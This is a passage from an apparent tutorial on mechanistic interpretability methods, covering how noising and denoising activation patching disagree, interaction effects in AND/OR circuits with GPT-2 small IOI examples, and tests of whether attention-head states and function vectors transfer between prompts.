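Side effects can appear on similar prompts or in unrelated abilities, and *PatchBench* (2026) tests for both. It takes 50 prompts on which a given model failed, applies a steering method meant to correct the failures, and tests the steered model on newly generated prompts close to the originals. It also tests the steered model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check whether the correction damaged its general knowledge. For a claim about a single concept, a researcher should also measure effects on related concepts, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues did with tense and sentiment.

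Finally, the researcher can ablate the same direction on prompts that naturally produce the behaviour, by subtracting the activation's projection on the unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

If the behaviour survives ablation of the direction, the vector may be able to induce the behaviour without the network normally depending on that direction, or a backup component may be compensating. If the behaviour weakens, the direction may still be illusory. In the two-coordinate example, ablating the diagonal changes the clean activation from (2, 0) to (1, −1) and lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, so the direction looks both sufficient and necessary. But ablating the whole component changes the activation to (0, 0) and leaves the logit difference at 1, so the network was not using the component.

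## When removal and restoration disagree

Denoising head 9.9 has almost nine times the effect of noising it. Denoising puts the head's clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, while noising puts its corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt, so the rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each experiment. The difference between their effects is therefore evidence about how the head works with other components, and a researcher can measure it with four forward passes.

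### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with two hypothetical circuits. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the AND circuit, C is active only if both A and B are active. In the OR circuit, either one is enough. Suppose that A and B are active on the clean prompt (1) and inactive on the corrupted prompt (0). These are the four runs needed to test A:

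| Run | A | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A's corrupted value (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A's clean value (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The denoising effect is the increase in the corrupted run's output when A takes its clean value. It is 0 − 0 = 0 in the AND circuit and 1 − 0 = 1 in the OR circuit. The noising effect is the decrease in the clean run's output when A takes its corrupted value. It is 1 − 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 = 0 for OR. The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so it is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

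*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate, a circuit in which C is the sum of A and B. The output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising or denoising either A or B alone gives 1, and the interaction is 0.

AND structures arise whenever one step depends on another. In a second example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising a single activation inside the network finds only the neuron, because restoring the head leaves "Peace" missing.

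Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects the earlier computation on the clean input. A late component can therefore pass a denoising test even though the behaviour depends on many earlier components, which remain corrupted during the test.

### Pure effects and interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general version of this arithmetic from causal mediation analysis. Let $Y_{rc}$ be the metric when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt ($r=1$) or the corrupted one ($r=0$), and the component has its clean ($c=1$) or corrupted ($c=0$) value. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

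$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}.$$

The pure direct effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its corrupted value:

$$\mathrm{PDE} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

The interaction effect is

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

Adding PIE and INT cancels two terms and leaves the noising effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}.$$

Adding PDE as well gives the total effect of changing the prompt:

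$$\mathrm{TE} = Y_{11} - Y_{00} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

For the AND circuit, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect is interaction. For the OR circuit, it gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. Each route alone can produce the full output, so adding the two pure effects counts it twice, and the negative interaction corrects the total.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, but Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) uses that name for a different quantity. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The network equivalent is a corrupted run with one clean activation, which is denoising.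 Checking which run received the patch is safer than relying on the name.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction can describe a real process, though epidemiologists have often treated it as a nuisance. Acid reflux can inflame the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. It causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so its effect is all interaction. Damage to the gonads from high radiation exposure is irreversible and can cause infertility after the exposure ends, so its effect is purely indirect. A network component with a large positive interaction resembles the inflammation because it contributes only when something else supplied by the clean prompt is present.

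### When the interaction vanishes

Let $z'$ be the residual stream in the corrupted run at the point where the component adds its output. Changing to the clean prompt changes the component's output by $\delta_C$ and everything else in the stream at that point by $\delta_R$. If $\Psi(z)$ is the final metric as a function of this stream, the four runs give

$$Y_{00}=\Psi(z'), \quad Y_{01}=\Psi(z'+\delta_C), \quad Y_{10}=\Psi(z'+\delta_R), \quad Y_{11}=\Psi(z'+\delta_C+\delta_R).$$

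These points are the corners of a parallelogram $P$. Denoising and noising both move along $\delta_C$, but on opposite sides of $P$. If $\Psi$ is flat, like a tilted plane, both moves change the metric by the same amount. If it curves, they may not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_C^\top \bar H\, \delta_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_C\rVert\,\lVert\delta_R\rVert\,\max_{z\in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert,$$

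where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $\bar H$ is its average over $P$, and the norm of the matrix is the strongest curvature in any direction.

The toy circuits fit this formula. Let $z'=(0,0)$, $\delta_C=(1,0)$ and $\delta_R=(0,1)$. The function $\Psi = z_1z_2$ has the same four outputs as the AND circuit. Its only non-zero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1, so the interaction is 1 and equals the bound. The OR circuit corresponds to $\Psi = z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$, which has a mixed derivative of −1. The ADDER gate corresponds to $\Psi=z_1+z_2$, which has no curvature, so the interaction is zero.

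The interaction is zero if the component has the same output on both prompts, if the rest of the stream is the same on both, or if the effects of the two changes on the metric add. It is small when the network is almost linear over the parallelogram, as it is for the three circuit heads in GPT-2 small's last layer. Only an MLP and a final normalisation follow these heads, and the heads' measured interactions are all 0.021 or less.

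The bound is only an upper limit. Two very different prompts allow a large interaction but do not guarantee one.

### What each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner, but with three unrelated names. The table shows the average effects on the logit difference for six heads, with their ranks among all 144 from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

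| Head | Group | Denoising effect (PIE) | Rank | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | 1 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | 2 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | 4 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | 19 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 1 |
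| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

The name movers have large denoising effects and negative interactions. Restoring head 9.9's clean output has a large effect in a corrupted run, where nothing else supplies "Mary", but replacing that output has a small effect in a clean run, where other heads also supply it. Restoring head 9.6's clean output in a corrupted run raises the logit difference, and so does replacing that output in a clean run, by 0.47. A researcher would rank 9.6 as the second most helpful head using only denoising, but among the three most harmful using only noising.

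A different method also found that head 9.6 can help or harm. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured how adding each of ten parts of the IOI circuit to every combination of the others affects the model's predictions. Adding head 9.6 made the predictions worse in at least one combination and improved them in others.

The S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the opposite pattern, with denoising effects close to zero and positive interactions. This is because these heads help the name movers choose between the names in the sentence, but the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring the signal to avoid the repeated name can hardly raise the logit of "Mary" if there is no "Mary" for a name mover to copy. Restoring a name mover works because its clean output already carries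 the name.

The denoising and noising rankings each miss a different part of the circuit. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does under denoising. Subtracting the interaction from the noising effect would not produce a better ranking, because the result is the denoising effect, which puts the other eight heads outside the top 26.

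A head's effect also varies between sentences. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the size of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the mean is precise, but it may poorly predict the head's effect in any one sentence.

How much the noising and denoising rankings disagree depends on the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found rank correlations between the two ranging from 0.996, where the order is almost identical, to 0.10, where the rankings are nearly unrelated, across the tasks, kinds of prompt pair and models they tested. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a ranking from one direction will hold in the other.

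### How the corrupted prompt hides a head

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the original names instead of replacing all three, the interactions shrank and the two rankings nearly matched. Both prompts are then ordinary IOI sentences with a repeated name, so most of the circuit performs its function in both runs.

Despite this agreement, noising with swapped names misses all four induction heads. Two experiments can agree because neither can detect a particular component with the prompt pair used.

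Whether denoising detects a component can also depend on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt used three unrelated names, restoring a single S-inhibition head raised the logit difference by at most 0.25. Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", and restoring all four S-inhibition heads together repaired the corrupted run completely. Part of this difference comes from restoring the heads as a group, but Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompt also still contained "Mary", which the name movers could copy.

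Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for components. Small changes make denoising more sensitive because less is missing from the corrupted run. They also make noising less sensitive because fewer components respond to the change. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed explanation mentions. The researcher then noises every component outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.

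### Removing every head does less damage than removing the circuit

Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising only the circuit lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual pairs do not explain the result.

The smaller figure, 3.68, is the total effect of changing the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word, so once every head has its corrupted output, the computation at the final "to" is the same as in the corrupted run. The corrupted sentence mentions neither candidate, so GPT-2 small should give them roughly equal probabilities.

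Noising only the circuit pushes the logit difference about 1.07 lower still, so the model leans towards the wrong name. The 118 heads outside the circuit still respond to the clean prompt, and without the circuit their combined contribution favours "John". When the circuit is intact, the same heads help, and noising them costs 1.44. The interaction between the two groups accounts for the difference:

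$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67,$$

which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had made a similar observation by removing connections between components rather than removing heads. For the IOI circuit and a circuit that compares years, removing all the model's connections did less damage than removing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a prompt with changed words, but not when they were zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

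Removing the IOI circuit did more damage in their tests than removing random sets of connections of the same size, so the result does not count against the circuit. But 4.75 cannot be the share of the behaviour that passes through the 26 heads, because a share cannot exceed 1.

### Interactions between two heads

The interaction effect for a single head combines its relations with everything else in the network. To study one pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise two heads separately and then together. If $D(S)$ is the drop in the metric after noising the set $S$ in a clean run, the cross-interaction is

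$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\}).$$

This is also the change in A's noising effect once B is removed. A negative value means each head matters less without the other, and a positive value means it matters more.

The signs for AND and OR are now the reverse of those for a single component:

| Circuit | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Cross-interaction of A and B | Interaction of A alone |
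|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The reversal comes from the order of subtraction. The single-component interaction is A's effect with the rest of the network clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted. The cross-interaction is A's effect with B corrupted minus its effect with B clean.

The AND pattern is clear in the IOI circuit. All 36 interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are negative. The strongest is −0.503, between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. The S-inhibition heads depend on what the earlier heads write, so removing both members of a pair partly repeats the same damage.

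The backup heads are less uniform. Noising head 10.2 alone lowers performance by 0.05, but noising it after the three name movers are removed lowers performance by 0.31, as expected in an OR circuit. Head 11.2 harms the intact model but helps it once the name movers are removed. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that most resemble name movers, have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Their cross-interactions show that they do not compensate for the missing name movers, although their negative single-component interactions suggest redundancy.

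A positive cross-interaction doesn't always indicate a backup either. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by each negative name mover, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. A harmful head that becomes less harmful produces the same sign as a helpful head that becomes more useful. AND and OR describe only helpful components, so interpreting the sign of an interaction requires knowing the individual effects first.

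Ablating two components together can also reveal overlap that ablating each one alone understates. In the year-comparison task, GPT-2 small sees a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the preference for a valid year by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier researchers had described the early MLPs as a chain, but if they were only a chain, the joint damage would be smaller than the sum. MLP 2 seems to partly compensate when MLP 1 is ablated.

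Papers label the same sign differently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses the same joint-minus-sum formula but calls a negative value redundancy and a positive one coupling. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, ablating a set of attention heads and a set of MLP units together had 1.806 less effect than the sum of the separate ablations, which the study interprets as overlap. In the toy circuits, a negative value comes from an AND circuit, where neither component can replace the other, while the interchangeable components of an OR circuit give a positive value. The AlphaMed result could mean that the heads and MLP units belong to one chain, or that the metric could not fall much further. The study did not replicate the measurement.

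### When neither test finds anything

A component can matter even if noising, denoising and the interaction are all zero. Suppose that the output is

$$(A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR } (C \text{ AND } D),$$

with all four components active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. Noising A has no effect because C and D still produce the output. Denoising A has no effect because B is still missing. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Yet noising A and C together destroys the behaviour, and denoising A and B together restores it.

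Noising and denoising test a component in only two settings, with everything else clean or everything else corrupted. With three other components there are eight settings, and A makes a difference in three of them, when B is clean and at least one of C and D is corrupted. Aghilar and colleagues generalise this idea by calculating how much each component improves the prediction on its own, with all others replaced, and then finding its smallest and largest improvements across all settings. The smallest is the component's unique contribution. They call the improvement on its own minus the smallest "redundancy", and the largest minus the improvement on its own "synergy". For A, the largest improvement is 1, although both standard tests give 0.

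Testing pairs is not always enough. Aghilar and colleagues consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. If random values replace all three bits, restoring one or two of them leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only restoring all three guarantees the original output. They prove that some standard pair scores are zero for every pair here, while others divide the three-way effect among the pairs, so it looks like a two-way effect. But testing every combination is practical only for small groups, such as the ten heads (1,024 combinations) in their IOI experiment.

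### Choosing the next experiment

A disagreement is informative only if both experiments use the same prompt pairs, token positions and metric. Mean ablation cannot be the noising experiment here because no input produces the average activation, so there is no matching corrupted run to restore. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as an effect, for example by measuring random components of the same kind.

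Chen and colleagues used this disagreement to sort the connections in a circuit. They labeled a connection AND if only a noising search found it, OR if only a denoising search did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, and AND connections typically from heads with different functions.

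These labels depend on the two searches finding about the same number of connections. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND. The labels also depend on the order of testing. If a denoising search of an AND circuit restores A first and leaves it restored after finding no effect, it will attribute the whole effect to B. If it starts with B, it will attribute the effect to A. Adding the denoising search made the circuits more complete but not noticeably more faithful, so a faithfulness score would not reveal the OR connections that noising alone misses.

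When noising a component has an effect but denoising it does not, another possible explanation is that noising disturbed other parts of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately, but singing recovers after a permanent lesion, because the sudden change upsets other circuits that can later adjust. The paper recommends stating what operation a component performs and testing a prediction that does not follow from a rival account. For an S-inhibition head, one such prediction is that noising it increases the name movers' attention to "John".

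The opposite result, where restoring a component has an effect but removing it does not, can occur for every carrier of a signal at once. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs prompt pairs on which restoring any single carrier is sufficient and no single carrier is necessary. The paper ablates weights rather than activations, but an OR circuit gives the same pattern under activation patching.

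When removing and restoring a component have effects with opposite signs, as for head 9.6, the component's role depends on the rest of the network. A researcher should report both effects and look for the heads that change that role.

| Result | Simplest explanation | What else could explain it | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising and denoising both have an effect | The component carries information about the difference between the prompts and adds it to the output, or all the relevant information passes through it | The effects agree only for this prompt pair, which may hide other components | Repeat with a corrupted prompt that removes more of the task, and compare the sizes of the effects |
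| Noising only | The component needs a partner that the corrupted run lacks (AND) | The replacement disturbs later components | Denoise it together with the suspected partner, or use a corrupted prompt that keeps the partner working |
| Denoising only | Another component can do the same work (OR) | Later components cancel its contribution in the clean run, the metric is near its ceiling, or the patch opens a dormant pathway | Noise it together with suspected backups, and measure each backup before and after the component is gone |
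| Neither | The component does not carry the difference between these prompts | It belongs to one of several multi-step routes, or its activation is the same on both prompts although the network needs it | Compare its activations on the two prompts, change the corrupted prompt, then noise and denoise small groups |

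## Testing whether a component's state transfers

The transfer claim is that a component's state keeps its effect when a researcher moves it into a different context. Noising and denoising do not test this claim. Researchers also say a finding "transfers" when it holds on other inputs or in other models. The finding that head 9.9 copies names might hold for every kind of sentence, even if moving the head's output from one sentence into another had no useful effect.

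### Moving a state into another prompt

Quirke tested attention heads on short questions with one right answer. For clock times, the test works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that match in template, items and answer format but ask for different computations. The source might ask for the time two hours after 5:00, and the target for the time two hours before 5:00.
2. Run the source prompt and record the head's activations at the chosen token positions.
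3. Run the target prompt with those activations in place of the head's own.
4. Measure the log probability of the source answer (7:00) and the correct answer (3:00), and check whether the model's top-ranked answer changes.
5. Repeat with control sources.

If the head's state specifies addition, the patched model's answer should move towards 7:00. But a head that carried only the answer "7:00" would have the same effect. Each control tests one alternative explanation, such as this one. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers in a loop, warns that replacing a whole residual state may transfer its meaning, its stage of computation and other context at once.

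| Control | What the researcher patches in | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The state from a prompt that asks for the target's own computation in a different context | The patch moves general context, not the computation |
| Same answer | The state from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The patch moves the answer or something linked to it |
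| Same prompt | The target's own clean state | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any change of that size would do |

Quirke counts a state as transferable only if the patch outperforms these controls and changes the model's answers. A small rise in log probability shows that the patch affects the model, but not that it transfers a computation.

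A patch that wrecks the model's output can look like a change of answer, so *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a change only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches from prompts that have the same rule but entirely different tokens, so any effect that remains cannot come from the particular tokens.

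*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a graded version of the random control. It replaces each successful patch $h$ with a state of the same length whose cosine similarity to $h$ is $\alpha$. One way to build such a state is

$$h_\alpha = \lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;u\right),$$

where $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to unit length and $u$ is a random unit vector at right angles to it. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original patch, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the length is left. If the patch still works at $\alpha = 0$, its success did not depend on what the state contained.

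### A head that repairs its own prompt but does not carry addition

In Quirke's clearest example, ablating five heads in Qwen2.5 7B selectively damaged answers about clock times. The ablation divided the probability of a correct answer by about 6.5, a drop of 1.875 nats (natural-log units). A probe could also decode task information from these heads.

The next test was same-prompt repair. Quirke set a head's output to zero at every position, then restored its clean activation only at the prompt's positions or only at the answer's. If $D$ is the damage from the ablation and $D'$ is the damage left after restoring, the repaired share is

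$$\frac{D - D'}{D}.$$

Unlike denoising, this test never changes the prompt, so it shows when the network needs the head rather than what information the head carries. Head 0.0 had the most selective effect of the five. For this head, restoring the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired 6%, so Qwen needs it mainly while processing the question.

Necessity, decodability and repair had all been established for the head, but these results don't show that later layers use its output to select the operation. Quirke tested this by moving the head's state from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt. The source answer's log probability rose by 1.209 nats, multiplying its probability by about 3.4. Without controls, this increase could be mistaken for a transfer of addition.

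In the same-computation control, however, the rise was 1.338 nats, compared with 1.209 for the main patch. The source and target in this control specified the same operation, so the patch had no change of operation to transfer. A transfer claim requires the main patch to have the larger effect, but its effect was 0.129 nats smaller. Patching all five heads gave the same pattern, with 1.328 for the main patch and 1.600 for the control.

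The patch also raised the scores of other candidates, including impossible answers. Quirke concludes that the patch moves broad context from the source prompt. This larger effect could be masking a small one specific to addition, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

### The other heads

Quirke studied Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five families of tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. Eight representative heads or groups of heads passed all three weaker tests, with at least 70% of the damage repaired from the prompt positions, but none passed the transfer test.

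| Model and family | Heads | Damage repaired from prompt positions | Change in source answer's log probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
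| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control had a similar effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | Top five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Control had a similar effect |

Without controls, changed answers are also not enough to show that a component's state transfers. Patching the top five Mistral heads for comparisons changed the top-ranked answer on 9.9% of prompts and lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. But the same-answer control lowered accuracy more, from 72.5% to 60.0%.

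Some heads could not have passed the transfer test because the network uses them too late. Restoring Qwen's head 23.12 at the answer positions repaired all the damage that ablating it did to arithmetic, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%. The head seems to contribute to the answer after Qwen has processed the question.

A small subspace of Qwen's head 14.15, which carried information about order in numbers, letters and dates, came closest to a positive result. Adding the corresponding change to a later layer raised the source answer's log probability by up to 0.222, and stronger additions had larger effects. But it didn't change the model's choice on any of ten prompts where the leading answers were close, and same-answer controls could have similar effects.

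### Why the failures do not prove absence

A test that never succeeds may be unable to detect transfer, so Quirke tried it on states known to work. One was an average activation from prompts that demonstrate a comparison task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same activation left the success rate at 0.00.

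Quirke calls the first case writing and the second overriding. Overriding is harder because the target's instruction is still in the prompt, where other components can read it. The tests on heads all required overriding, so success at writing does not show that those tests could have detected a transferable state.

As a positive control for overriding, Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer, each from different random starting weights, to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the requested operation in a compact residual state. In that copy, adding the difference between the average states for the two operations raised the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94. Adding the best random vector of equal length gave a rate of 0.33. The other two copies had no strong state to recover, so they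 provide no evidence about the test's sensitivity.

Quirke also looked for a transferable state in Qwen on two-step problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. With $a=5$, $b=3$ and $c=2$, the answer is 16 for plus and 4 for minus. A direction in the residual stream clearly separated the two operations, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from plus to minus and 0 of 32 from minus to plus. The same happened with $(a \pm b) + c$.

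Zero successes in 32 trials do not mean that the true rate is zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which a run of 32 failures would have a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109.$$

This is well below the 0.30 rate Quirke chose in advance as the reference effect. The result rules out a large effect for this direction, at this layer and under these conditions. The evidence is weaker for the multiplication problems in one direction, where the added vector hardly changed the output. No positive control showed that a change at the chosen layer could override the operation.

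The head experiments also used only 25 items per family, all in fixed templates, and many of the transfer effects have no confidence intervals. An MLP, a direction in the residual stream or a larger group of heads might carry the operation instead. So the evidence shows that necessity, decodability and repair do not imply transfer, but these models may still have a transferable state.

### Function vectors

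In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known example of a state that does transfer. Their prompts showed ten examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites, and ended with a new query. For each task, they averaged each attention head's output at the last token across its prompts. They then shuffled the example answers so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, patched in one head's average at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

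This is denoising with an average activation. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks. The function vector is the sum of those heads' averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{C \in \mathcal{A}} \bar C_t.$$

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating into French.

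| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that performance the vector recovers. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they included the other queries.

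The vectors also worked in contexts unlike their sources. The antonym vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 0.0% to 61.1% on the sentence "When I think of x, I usually", where x is a query word. Across 20 new templates for the six tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, though it varied widely between templates.

A function vector might make a model perform a task just by favouring a list of likely answers, such as plural nouns for a pluralising task. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched each function vector only on the 100 tokens it favoured most. The substitute for antonyms reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the original does more than favour those tokens.

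The vector may also carry more than the intended task. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the given word and then kept writing in French. A prompt with no examples states no competing task, so these results concern introducing a task rather than overriding one. They are compatible with Quirke's failures at overriding.

#### In other models

The results vary much more in later models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and a related method on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families. With settings close to the original ones, function vectors reached 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of the model–task pairs. Searching over the layer, the number of heads and the vector's strength raised this to 52%. Even then, 24% of the pairs did not reach half the five-example accuracy.

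The searched figures are also biased upward, because Da Silva and colleagues took each pair's best result over many settings, using 50 test items per task. Some settings multiplied the vector by up to 64, which raises the usual doubt about oversized steering vectors.

A few heads are not always enough. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no clear pattern to explain why some responded and others did not.

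*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that, across 40 tasks, function vectors restored accuracy on shuffled prompts in most of the models tested, but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors could not get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks when the prompt had no examples. It also found that effective vectors tended to come only from the colon just before each answer, so a failed transfer may mean that the researcher copied from the wrong token.

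#### In other formats

A vector can also transfer its source's format along with the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models, presenting each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

They selected heads in two ways. The causal heads were those whose outputs on clean prompts restored the right answer when patched into prompts with disrupted examples. The sum of these heads' outputs is a function vector. To find invariant heads, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and scored how well the similarities tracked whether the two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of the invariant heads' outputs a concept vector.

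The top five causal heads and the top five invariant heads did not overlap in any of the four models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, although each could make the model perform the task in the format it came from.

In one example, the prompt mixed antonyms with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability after steering with each antonym vector.

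| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French vector carries something closer to "antonym, in French", and the multiple-choice vector mainly makes the model start a multiple-choice answer. A researcher who tested only the English vector would see neither effect and would conclude that it carries the idea of an antonym.

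Concept vectors had little effect on prompts with no examples, although they look like the better candidates for a portable state. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but cannot start one. A representation that is the same in every format may therefore affect the output in only some of them.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched heads across formats, to check whether the split came from patching within one format. This patching again picked out some of the causal heads and none of the invariant ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest effect was a 0.23 rise in the right answer's probability when patching from multiple-choice into open-ended English, but only 0.02 in the opposite direction. Even the largest effects were tiny for patches into multiple-choice prompts, although Opiełka and colleagues call the function vector heads the main causal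 mechanism in all formats.

### Carrying a finding to new inputs or models

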